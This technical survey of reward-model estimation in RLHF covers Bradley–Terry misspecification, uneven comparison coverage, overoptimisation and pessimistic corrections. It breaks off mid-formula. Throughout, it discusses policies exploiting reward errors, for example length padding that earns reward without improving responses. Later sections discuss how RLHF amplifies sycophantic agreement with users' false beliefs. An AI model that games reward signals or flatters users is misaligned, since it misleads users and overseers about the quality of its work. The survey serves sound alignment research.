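Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, find evidence that reward models trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss generalise poorly to unseen inputs. They trace this mainly to excessive variation in the length of the feature vector. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, doubling the vector's length doubles the reward, even if its direction stays the same. They added a term to the loss that limits this variation. Reward models trained with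 the new loss were more accurate than their competitors in all four tests of generalisation, which covered different combinations of prompts and responses. A policy trained on the resulting rewards wrote responses that were 40% shorter and scored 7% higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. At least some of the extra text written under the plain loss had therefore earned reward without improving the responses.

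## How the choice of pairs changes the rewards when preferences do not fit the model

When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated rewards depend on which pairs judges compare, no matter how many votes the judges cast. Uneven coverage makes some rewards noisier than others even when the model is correct, but enough extra votes on the same pairs will correct that noise.

Real preferences are unlikely to fit the model exactly. As Fang and colleagues point out, m responses have m(m − 1)/2 win probabilities, but the model has only m − 1 free parameters to reproduce them. With 100 responses, it has 99 parameters to reproduce 4,950 probabilities. The model also implies strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. Cyclic preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors,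 break this rule, and so do many milder patterns.

### What the fit minimises

Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the expected training loss for responses to one prompt is

C + Σ q_ij D(p_ij, σ(r_i − r_j)),

where q_ij is the share of comparisons that are between i and j, p_ij is the real probability that i wins, and C doesn't depend on the rewards. The sum counts each pair once. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted probabilities,

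D(p, s) = p log(p/s) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − s)),

which is zero when s equals p and grows as they move apart.

If the model is correct, one set of rewards makes every D zero, so the shares don't matter as long as the comparison graph is connected. If the model is wrong, some errors are unavoidable, and the fit gives more weight to those in pairs that judges compare more often. Pairs that judges never compare have zero weight, so errors there don't affect the fit.

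The same trade-off affects reward models with shared features. Suppose judges choose the longer of two essays 70% of the time but the shorter of two factual answers 70% of the time. If a reward model has a single weight for length and 90% of the comparisons are between essays, it will learn that the longer response wins 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of the time. It will then reward length in factual answers, against the judges' preference. Collecting more data in the same proportions won't correct this. A network that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt could learn both preferences if it has enough comparisons of factual answers.

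### Three responses with unlimited data

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 50% of the time. These figures can arise even if every judge has a consistent ranking, for example if 50% of judges rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, 20% rank them C, A, B, and 10% rank them C, B, A.

If judges compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted gaps are both log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The predicted gap between A and C is 1.69, so the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the prediction is 63%. The table gives results for several designs with equal numbers of A–B and B–C comparisons.

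| A–C comparisons per A–B comparison | Predicted chance that A beats B | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | 57% | 63% |
| 10 | 51% | 52% |
| *Judges' actual preference* | *70%* | *50%* |

Without A–C comparisons, the model can fit every observed win rate exactly, because the graph of compared pairs has no cycles and there are as many free reward differences as compared pairs. No test on these data could therefore show that the model is wrong. The same is true if judges compare every response only with one reference response. Detecting the problem requires a design with cycles.

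When judges compare all three pairs equally often, each prediction is off by 13 percentage points, which is easy to detect with enough votes. This fit matches its own data less closely than the fit without A–C comparisons, but its average D over all three pairs is lower, at 0.037 compared with 0.108.

The usual error bars cover only random error, so they don't capture the error from a model that doesn't fit. With a million votes split between A–B and B–C, the 95% interval for the reward gap between A and C is 1.69 to 1.70, although the judges have no preference between them.

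### Rewards that depend on who wrote the responses

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case where the Bradley–Terry model always holds. If the winner and loser are drawn independently for each prompt, the best-fitting reward of a response y is

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing it as a winner and as a loser.

Half of Olmo 3's pairs come close to this, because a response from a strong model is automatically preferred to one from a weak model. For these pairs, the best-fitting reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak model to write the response. A response that the strong model is 20 times as likely to write gets a reward of log 20, or 3.0, even if the only reason is a characteristic turn of phrase. A different weak model would produce different rewards. A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model is therefore no evidence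 that the reward measures quality.

By contrast, if someone writes the winner by editing the loser, the two are far from independent. Pukdee and colleagues regard this dependence as a warning sign that the model may not fit.

### An experiment with cyclic preferences

Pukdee and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong. They generated preferences among 16 responses from known rewards, then altered those preferences in loops of three. In each loop, A gained some wins over B, B gained as many over C, and C gained as many over A. Each response's total number of wins stayed the same, so the best-fitting rewards did too, but those rewards could no longer reproduce the win probabilities.

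With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted win probabilities was 0.066 for the altered preferences and 0.028 for the original ones. The larger error was still falling slowly, from 0.072 with a quarter as many comparisons, but more comparisons can never eliminate all of it. The fitted rewards were about equally close to their target in both cases, with root-mean-square errors of 0.073 and 0.098. Rewards can therefore stabilize while the probabilities they imply remain wrong.

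It follows from the theorem that the choice of pairs changes the rewards when preferences do not fit the model. The experiment did not test this, because its alterations left each pair's share of comparisons unchanged. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, comparing all three pairs equally often gives the responses the same reward. If judges never compare C with A, the fit predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when A actually wins only 33%.

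### Near-copies of a response

A dataset can also give some comparisons too much weight by including many responses that are almost the same. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three groups of judges. From best to worst, 40% of the judges rank the responses A, B, C; 30% rank them C, A, B; and 30% rank them B, C, A. Overall, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% and C beats A 55%.

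When judges compare every pair equally often, A has the highest average win rate and therefore the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of C changes the winner to B, because B does well against C, whereas A does not. A's lead over B of about 0.12 becomes a deficit of about 0.10. The shift is small, but a policy trained to maximize reward would now favor B over A, even though no judge's opinion has changed. If preferences fitted the Bradley–Terry model and data were unlimited, the copy would have made no difference.

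Procaccia and colleagues then tried this with neural networks. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and acted as judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. In the original dataset, descriptions that emphasised romance had the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, descriptions that emphasised art had the highest average reward.

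Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data, so near-copies split the weight that one response would have had. Each comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. With this method, the average rewards for the three topics were roughly the same in both datasets.

The method requires choosing the space that responses occupy and how to measure the distance between them. It also gives the most weight to unusual responses, which is risky when data are sparse. If 10 of 1,000 comparisons get half the total weight, an average over the data is about as noisy as one from 40 equally weighted comparisons. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that judges compare every pair many times. Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how common harmful near-copies are, and they expect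 ordinary descriptions of Paris to be less sharply divided by topic.

Reweighting also can't always recover the judges' average reward. Suppose every judge rates B above A by 0.69, so A wins a third of the time. A would also win a third of the time if half the judges rated B higher by 6.9 and the other half rated A higher by 0.69. The average gap would then be 3.1 instead of 0.69, but we can't tell the two populations apart from votes on this pair.

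### Near-certain preferences

When judges never compare two items directly, errors are especially large if the chain of comparisons linking them includes near-certain preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. The model multiplies the odds along the chain, so it predicts that A beats C 67% of the time.

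Training may get the 99% slightly wrong. If the learned probability is 98.01%, the prediction for A against C falls to 50%. If it is 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%). A change of about two percentage points for a pair in the data therefore changes the prediction for a pair outside it by almost 50 points.

The rate of change explains why:

change in p_AC / change in p_AB = p_AC(1 − p_AC)/[p_AB(1 − p_AB)].

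This ratio is 22 in the example. It is largest when the unseen pair is close and the observed pair is lopsided, because a near-certain win probability barely changes as the reward gap grows. The learned probabilities of 98.01% and 99.99% correspond to reward gaps of 3.9 and 9.2.

A small departure from the model can distort reward estimates as much as imprecise training. Suppose the true gap is 9.2 between A and B and 3.9 between C and B, so that careful judges would prefer A to C 99.5% of the time. If judges choose at random in 2% of comparisons, the fitted gaps shrink to 4.6 and 3.5, and the model predicts that A beats C only 75% of the time. Departures from the model can therefore shrink reward differences as well as exaggerate them.

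Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on synthetic preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and the first and third were never compared. The datasets differed in how often the second animal beat the third. Small changes in the data could move the trained model's preference on the missing pair from almost 0% to almost 100%. Some of the large changes occurred where the theory did not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the language model's existing biases and difficulties in training were responsible.

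Some researchers see a trade-off between representing strong preferences accurately and making stable predictions for unseen pairs. Training on pairs with an obvious winner can therefore make predictions for much closer pairs less reliable.

### When the ranking is still correct

Sun and colleagues argue that the right order can be enough. Their argument applies here too, but whether the order is right depends on the preferences and on which pairs are compared.

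When judges compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues show that this also holds with a common penalty on large rewards. If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every other response, so the ranking is correct even if the logistic curve does not fit the preferences.

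Uneven coverage can break this guarantee. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D. A beats B 55% of the time, C beats D 60%, and the better response wins 70% in every other pair. These preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But if judges compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, the fitted model ranks B above A and predicts that B beats A 60% of the time. Comparing all six pairs equally often would restore the correct order.

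If strong stochastic transitivity fails, the option that most judges prefer to each alternative may not get the highest reward, even when all pairs are compared equally often. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60%, while B beats C 90%. Most judges prefer A to either alternative, but B gets the highest reward because it has the highest average win rate. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that maximum likelihood estimates from models of this type do not always follow the majority.

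In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend reward fitting on the grounds that developers usually collect one vote per pair, whereas the counterexample of Noothigattu and colleagues relies on unequal numbers of comparisons. They prove that if judges compare every pair exactly once and one response wins all its comparisons, that response gets the highest reward. If the votes are consistent with a complete ranking, the fit recovers that ranking.

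However, the theorem applies to the recorded votes, which may differ from the majority's opinion. In the last example, with one vote per pair, A wins both its comparisons only 33% of the time, while B wins both of its own 40% of the time. The theorem also requires all the pairs for a prompt, and many datasets have only one pair per prompt. It covers only the winner's rank, because the winner's fitted lead is infinite by Ford's condition.

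For pairs with several votes, Xiao and colleagues propose keeping only the majority's choice. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, which puts A first in the example. But a 55% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote, so the method discards the information needed to estimate reward gaps.

Results from games are more encouraging. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that real game results don't fit the Bradley–Terry model and that players' strengths change over time, yet Elo ratings still predict results well. Ratings that predict better also tend to rank pairs better. But ratings learned from the games people play are most likely to predict other games between similar opponents, whereas a policy in training can start producing responses unlike those that judges compared.

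## Why optimising a policy favours overestimated responses

A response can have a high estimated reward because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Training makes such responses more likely in either case. The responses a trained policy prefers are therefore overestimated on average, even if the reward model overestimates and underestimates equally often.

### Picking the highest of many estimates

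Suppose one response, G, has a true reward of 1 and a hundred others have a true reward of 0. Judges compare each of the others with G ten times, so G takes part in 1,000 comparisons. One comparison across a gap of 1 has a Fisher information of 0.197. With G's reward fixed at 1 as the reference point, each of the other estimates therefore has a standard error of 1/√(10 × 0.197), or 0.71.

The hundred estimates scatter around 0, but the highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate here averages 1.8. Anyone who picks the response with the highest estimate will nearly always choose a bad response over G.

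The normal approximation is rough with so few votes, but the exact figures are similar. A bad response gets a higher estimate than G if it wins at least six of its ten comparisons, which has a probability of 2.8%. At least one of the hundred does this in 94% of datasets. About four of the hundred lose all ten comparisons and get an estimated reward of minus infinity, but these underestimates don't offset the overestimates because they don't affect which response has the highest estimate.

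Adding candidates slowly makes the problem worse. The highest estimate averages 1.1 among ten bad responses and 2.7 among 10,000. More comparisons reduce the problem much faster. With 100 per response, the standard error is 0.23, and a bad response would almost never get a higher estimate than G.

If coverage is uneven, the rarely compared responses cause nearly all the mistakes. For example, if 50 of the bad responses are each compared with G 1,000 times and the other 50 are each compared with it ten times, a bad response ranks above G in 76% of datasets, and it is almost always one with ten comparisons.

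### How the penalty turns errors into probabilities

Because of its Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, with weight τ (β in many papers), policy training doesn't simply pick the highest estimate. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/τ)/Z(x),

where r̂ is the estimated reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds of one response against another are therefore their starting odds multiplied by exp(estimated reward gap/τ).

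At τ = 0.1, overestimating a response by 1 multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose the starting policy writes this response once in 10,000 attempts, and all the alternatives are equally good and have accurate estimates. After training, the policy writes it 69% of the time. Underestimating the response by 1 would divide its odds by 22,000, but its probability was only 0.01% to begin with. Underestimates matter mostly for responses that the starting policy already writes often.

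Reward errors don't cancel out even when they average zero. If the error is normal with standard error s, it multiplies a response's odds by exp(s²/(2τ²)) on average. At τ = 0.1, this factor is 1.6 for a standard error of 0.1 and 90 for a standard error of 0.3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the effect of reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty falls. A larger τ reduces the effect of these errors, but it reduces the effect of true differences in quality in the same way.

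### Two errors from a single vote

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two errors that sparse data cause in policy training. In a Type I error, a poor response that was rarely compared looks good, so the policy learns to produce it. In a Type II error, a good response that was rarely compared looks bad, so training makes the policy stop producing it.

Their proofs use three responses and the same sampling scheme as the example with X, Y and Z. However large the number of comparisons N is, there is a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%, that the third response is compared exactly once and the vote favours the worse response.

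Infinite rewards play no part here. Each response has a score between 0 and 1, and the policy writes it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The proofs even assume that the training method already knows the best scores for the other two responses. These are the results for DPO when the single vote is wrong:

| True rewards | Error | Average reward at the start | Best possible | After DPO | KL divergence of the DPO policy from the start |
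|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Type I | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Type I | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Type II | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Type I errors can reduce average reward by more than 0.15 (Proposition 1). This result covers DPO and three variants: IPO, which changes the loss to reduce overfitting; SimPO, which drops the starting policy from the objective; and χPO, which uses a stronger measure of divergence. Type II errors can reduce average reward by more than 0.1 for these four methods and for DPO+SFT, which adds a term that raises the probability of winning responses (Proposition 2). Both results hold for χPO only if the penalty is not too strong, and the same condition applies to IPO in Proposition 2.

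Staying near the starting policy doesn't prevent either error. In the first row, the best policy has a divergence of 0.12 from the start, while the worse policy that DPO finds has a divergence of only 0.08, so any limit that allows the best policy also allows the worse one. Divergence measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of how many comparisons support the move. A stronger penalty in DPO doesn't help either, because the largest gap allowed fits a single vote best, whatever the value of τ.

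This problem is less severe when the compared responses come from the starting policy, because judges then compare its common responses often. χPO has a performance guarantee for this case. But developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses.

### POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a separate remedy for each error. The first, POWER, trains a policy to do well even under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. This is a form of pessimism, which the next section covers. POWER also replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses, weighted by the inverse of their length. In practice, the developer applies the Bradley–Terry loss to log-probabilities divided by response length and adds a term that favours winning responses.

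POWER's shortfall shrinks as 1/√N against any policy that the data cover well. In the Type I examples, it finds the best policy if the added term's weight is above roughly 4.7/N. In the Type II example, its shortfall is still more than 0.2 because the data barely cover the good response.

The second remedy, dynamic labels (the "DL" in POWER-DL), addresses Type II errors. Each pair's label starts as the recorded vote and moves during training towards the value at which the pair no longer changes the policy. For a frequently compared pair, the policy learns the judges' preference before the label reaches that value. For a rarely compared pair, the label reaches it before the policy has moved much, so the policy keeps roughly its original preference, including any mistakes.

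In tests on Llama-3-8B models, POWER-DL outscored DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 (with a correction for length) and up to 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, both tests of instruction following. Both of these gains came from one of the four settings tested, which used about 7,000 pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset. In the other three, the gains were 4.5 to 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 3.1 to 5.2 points on Arena-Hard. The table gives the win rates in the HelpSteer2 setting.

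| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 13.7% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 19.0% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 21.5% |

These scores don't establish that poor coverage caused DPO's lower results, because POWER-DL changes several things at once, including how length enters the loss. SimPO also divides by length, and it achieves about half of the AlpacaEval gain despite being vulnerable to both types of error. Dynamic labels add only 2.0 and 2.5 points.

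If coverage were the main cause, the gains should also be larger when the compared responses come from other models than when they come from the starting model. They were larger with HelpSteer2 (13.0 points on AlpacaEval against 6.3), but not with 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback (4.5 against 4.8).

### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training a policy on an estimated reward until its true quality falls while the estimate keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always in favour of the response with the higher gold reward. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from these labels, and the researchers optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence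 from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward was approximately

- d(α − βd) for choosing the response with the highest proxy reward among n (best-of-n)
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants that depend on the method, the proxy and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

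Training proxies on more comparisons generally gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, while making four passes through the same data was no better than making one. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier.

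Gao and colleagues also argue that ordinary random error can't explain why the gold reward falls. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, a response's expected true reward is a fixed fraction of its estimated reward, with both measured from their averages, so responses with higher estimates have higher true rewards on average. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data.

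But their argument assumes that errors have the same spread for every response, which is false when coverage is uneven. Suppose reward estimates have a standard error of 0.1 for 99% of responses and 3 for the other 1%, which are of a rarely compared kind. A standard error of 3 is about that of the response five units funnier than usual in the earlier example. In both groups, true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

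| Estimated reward | Share of the rarely compared kind at this estimate | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 15% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The errors average zero in both groups, yet the true reward falls once the estimate passes about 3, because most responses with higher estimates come from the rarely compared group. Sparse comparisons can therefore produce an overoptimisation curve by themselves. Unlucky votes can't have caused the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, since every label was correct. The remaining possible causes are features that the comparisons rarely varied and the limited capacity of the small proxies.

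How a policy's quality changes during optimisation also depends on which responses the proxy misjudges. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), reversing the proxy's ranking of the best responses leaves a policy's win rate acceptable at low divergence but makes it collapse as divergence grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly in a small model. When the proxy overrates rare, poor responses, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. When the largest overestimate is for a response that is already common, true reward falls from the start, so a policy can lose quality even at low divergence.

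### What recent studies find

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Let σ be the standard deviation of true rewards, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. No method can then improve the average reward by more than

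σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The dependence on M comes from the selection effect. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the largest of 2M normal draws is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The model has no shared features, so the comparisons provide no information about any response that was not compared.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew in line with √log M, which explained 97% to 99% of its variation. When noise changed a third of the labels, √log M explained 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M.

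Either way, growth is slow, since √log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The theory also implies that the allowed divergence K should grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies raising K by only about 0.7. This experiment added new prompts and used each response in exactly one comparison, so it measured the effect of dataset size but not of uneven coverage.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods. Updating the reward model during training may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy learned to predict an expert model's numerical scores.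 New data corrected the proxy each round, but the policy always overoptimised it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust.

### Biases that more votes would not remove

A policy may instead exploit errors that are consistent across the data. Suppose that when two equally good responses differ by one unit of length, judges choose the longer one 60% of the time. The fitted reward for each unit is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and collecting a million more votes will only make that estimate more precise. At τ = 0.1, this reward multiplies the odds of a response five units longer by about 600 million. Pessimism based on error bars would hardly help, because the error bar is tiny.

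In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) develop this explanation for flattery, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Their theory assumes unlimited comparisons, so coverage does not affect the results. They average the log-odds that judges prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one over such pairs. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and this average is positive, agreeing responses get a higher average reward, and mild optimisation makes the policy agree more often. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can have the same effect even when corrections score higher on average.

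Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. On these prompts, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement as n grew, while on the others it produced less. This supports their account of how optimisation amplifies a reward gap, but it doesn't show where the gap came from. They didn't examine the votes behind these reward models, and poor coverage of false beliefs could also favour agreement on some prompts.

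Consistent bias survives even in very large datasets. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork series, which were trained on 26 million pairs. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The agreement between models suggests a common bias, since independent random errors would usually differ, though the three Skywork models share their training data.

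The results for length are less uniform. An older reward model gave higher scores to long answers to maths problems, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link this penalty to data curation meant to remove the preference for length. Poor coverage might also contribute, if the curated data contain few comparisons between long correct answers and short wrong ones.

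Correcting one bias can also move the policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened responses, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that introduces another bias, so a developer has to examine responses from the newly trained policy.

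Some consistent errors still come from gaps in the comparisons. If longer responses in the data are nearly always better, a reward model can learn to reward length even though judges care only about quality. Comparisons between long, poor responses and short, good ones would separate the two. If the judges favour length or flattery, new pairs won't help unless the judges or their instructions also change. Checking agreement between judges won't reveal a bias they all share, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out for biases that come from shared working conditions.

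## Priors, error bars and pessimistic rewards as corrections

A developer who cannot collect more comparisons can still draw more cautious conclusions from the existing ones. Some methods shrink extreme rewards, while others estimate each reward's uncertainty and subtract a penalty for it. The comparisons contain no information about differences that never appeared in them, so every method has to fill those gaps with an assumption.

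### Adding a prior

A prior is a probability distribution for the rewards before anyone sees the votes. Suppose X wins its only comparison with Z, and the prior for X's lead d is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable lead after the vote is the one that maximises

log σ(d) − d²/2.

The first term is the log-likelihood, which by itself would push d to infinity. The second comes from the prior and pulls d back towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − σ(d) = d, so d = 0.40, and X's predicted chance of beating Z is 60% instead of 100%.

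Imaginary comparisons, like the ties in the KRACH hockey ratings, have a similar effect. If the developer adds half a win and half a loss, X has 1.5 wins to Z's 0.5. The fitted gap is then log 3, or 1.10, and the predicted chance that X beats Z is 75%.

Priors have little effect when there are many comparisons. When X has won 731 of 1,000 comparisons with Y, the standard normal prior lowers the fitted reward gap of 1.00 by only 0.005. The prior also orders records of different lengths sensibly, giving a gap of 1.24 for nine wins out of ten and 0.40 for a single win.

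### Who chooses the prior?

Policy training magnifies the effect of the choice of prior. The table shows the fitted gap after one win and the factor by which training at τ = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of producing X instead of Z.

| Prior on the gap | Fitted gap | Predicted chance that X beats Z | Multiplier on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 55 |
| One win and one loss added | 0.69 | 67% | 1,000 |
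| Half a win and half a loss added | 1.10 | 75% | 59,000 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 1.56 | 83% | 6 million |

If every response appears in only one comparison, the votes can't show how wide the prior should be. Any prior that treats the two responses alike gives each observed result a probability of 50%, so a narrow prior fits the data as well as a wide one. Repeated votes on the same pair do help. Two independent votes agree 59% of the time if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and 77% of the time if it is 3. In Bai and colleagues' data, researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 and an estimated gap of 0.67 after one win. This assumes that both groups had the same preferences. If they didn't, the typical gap within each group could be larger.

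For a neural reward model, developers usually put the prior on the weights by adding a penalty on their squared size to the loss. This restrains unusual responses less than ordinary ones. In the earlier example, seven of ten votes on humour went to the funnier response. A standard normal prior lowers the humour weight from 0.85 to 0.58, but a response five units funnier than usual still scores 2.9 higher than a usual one, which gives it a predicted win rate of 95%. Before any votes, this prior gives that difference in score a standard deviation of 5, so the prior is weakest for the extreme responses a policy may learn to produce.

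### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

A prior centred on zero treats an unknown response as average, so one lucky vote still puts a poor response ahead. Pessimism instead scores each response by a low plausible value of its reward. In their 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues start from the fitted weights ŵ and consider every set of weights within a certain distance of them. They give each policy the lowest average reward that any of these weights would assign it. For a single response with features φ, this is

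r_low = ŵ·(φ − v) − f √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ_λ⁻¹ (φ − v)).

Here v is the features of a reference response, and Σ_λ is the earlier matrix Σ, the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, with a small number λ added to each diagonal entry. The square root is large when a response differs from the reference in ways that judges rarely compared. The multiplier f comes from the error bound for the weights:

f = C√((k + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

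where k is the number of features, B limits the length of the weight vector, and C, δ and γ have the same meanings as in that bound.

The method picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's true average reward is below the best possible by at most a constant times the best policy's penalty. If the true weights are within the allowed distance, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the best policy's pessimistic value because the method picks the highest. The best policy's pessimistic value is below its true value by at most twice its penalty.

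The data therefore have to cover the difference between the best policy's average features and the reference. Bad responses can be arbitrarily rare. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the same guarantee holds relative to any other policy, such as the best one that the data cover well.

Ordinary maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which its expected shortfall stays above 0.1 however large the number of comparisons, n, becomes, while the pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

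The choice of reference matters because the reference never receives a penalty. If Z were the reference in the example with one vote, X would be penalised for Z's lack of data. This is the reason for choosing a common kind of response as the reference.

The guarantee also assumes that rewards have a known limit. Without one, a single win gives an infinite reward, and subtracting a finite penalty leaves it infinite. Zhu and colleagues saw this in their 2024 simulations, where pessimistic maximum likelihood also led to overoptimisation. Even with a limit, the theoretical multiplier is usually too large to use. If rewards range from −5 to 5, 1/γ is 150. A developer would have to choose a smaller multiplier by experiment, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

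For neural networks, it is hard to work out which weights are plausible. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy near its starting point can partly replace an explicit penalty. But Rashidinejad and Tian give examples in which a policy stays close to its starting point and still learns from a misleading vote.

A simpler use of pessimism is to generate N responses and pick the one with the highest pessimistic reward estimate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) computes this estimate by subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate that is meant to be large for responses unlike the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a statistical lower confidence bound and proves that the shortfall of the chosen response shrinks as 1/√n. For DPO, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference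 Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) develops a pessimistic version that does not require knowing which policy generated the compared responses.

A guarantee is also possible without pessimism. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, assume every reward lies between −L and L, so no true win rate is above σ(2L) or below σ(−2L). They move any observed win rate outside this range to the nearest limit. They then estimate each reward gap as a weighted sum of the log-odds of compared pairs, with weights that keep the variance low. If each pair keeps a fixed share of the data, the shortfall shrinks exponentially as n grows.

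That result applies once every relevant pair has many votes. After X wins once, the method gives X a lead of 2L, the largest gap it allows, so it prevents infinite rewards but not overconfident ones. Chen and Tan also prove that if the compared pairs don't span the feature differences between the candidate responses, no method's shortfall can approach zero for every possible set of true rewards.

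### How large should the penalty be?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from τ, the weight on the policy's divergence from its starting point. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, at a price of τ times the divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

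−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

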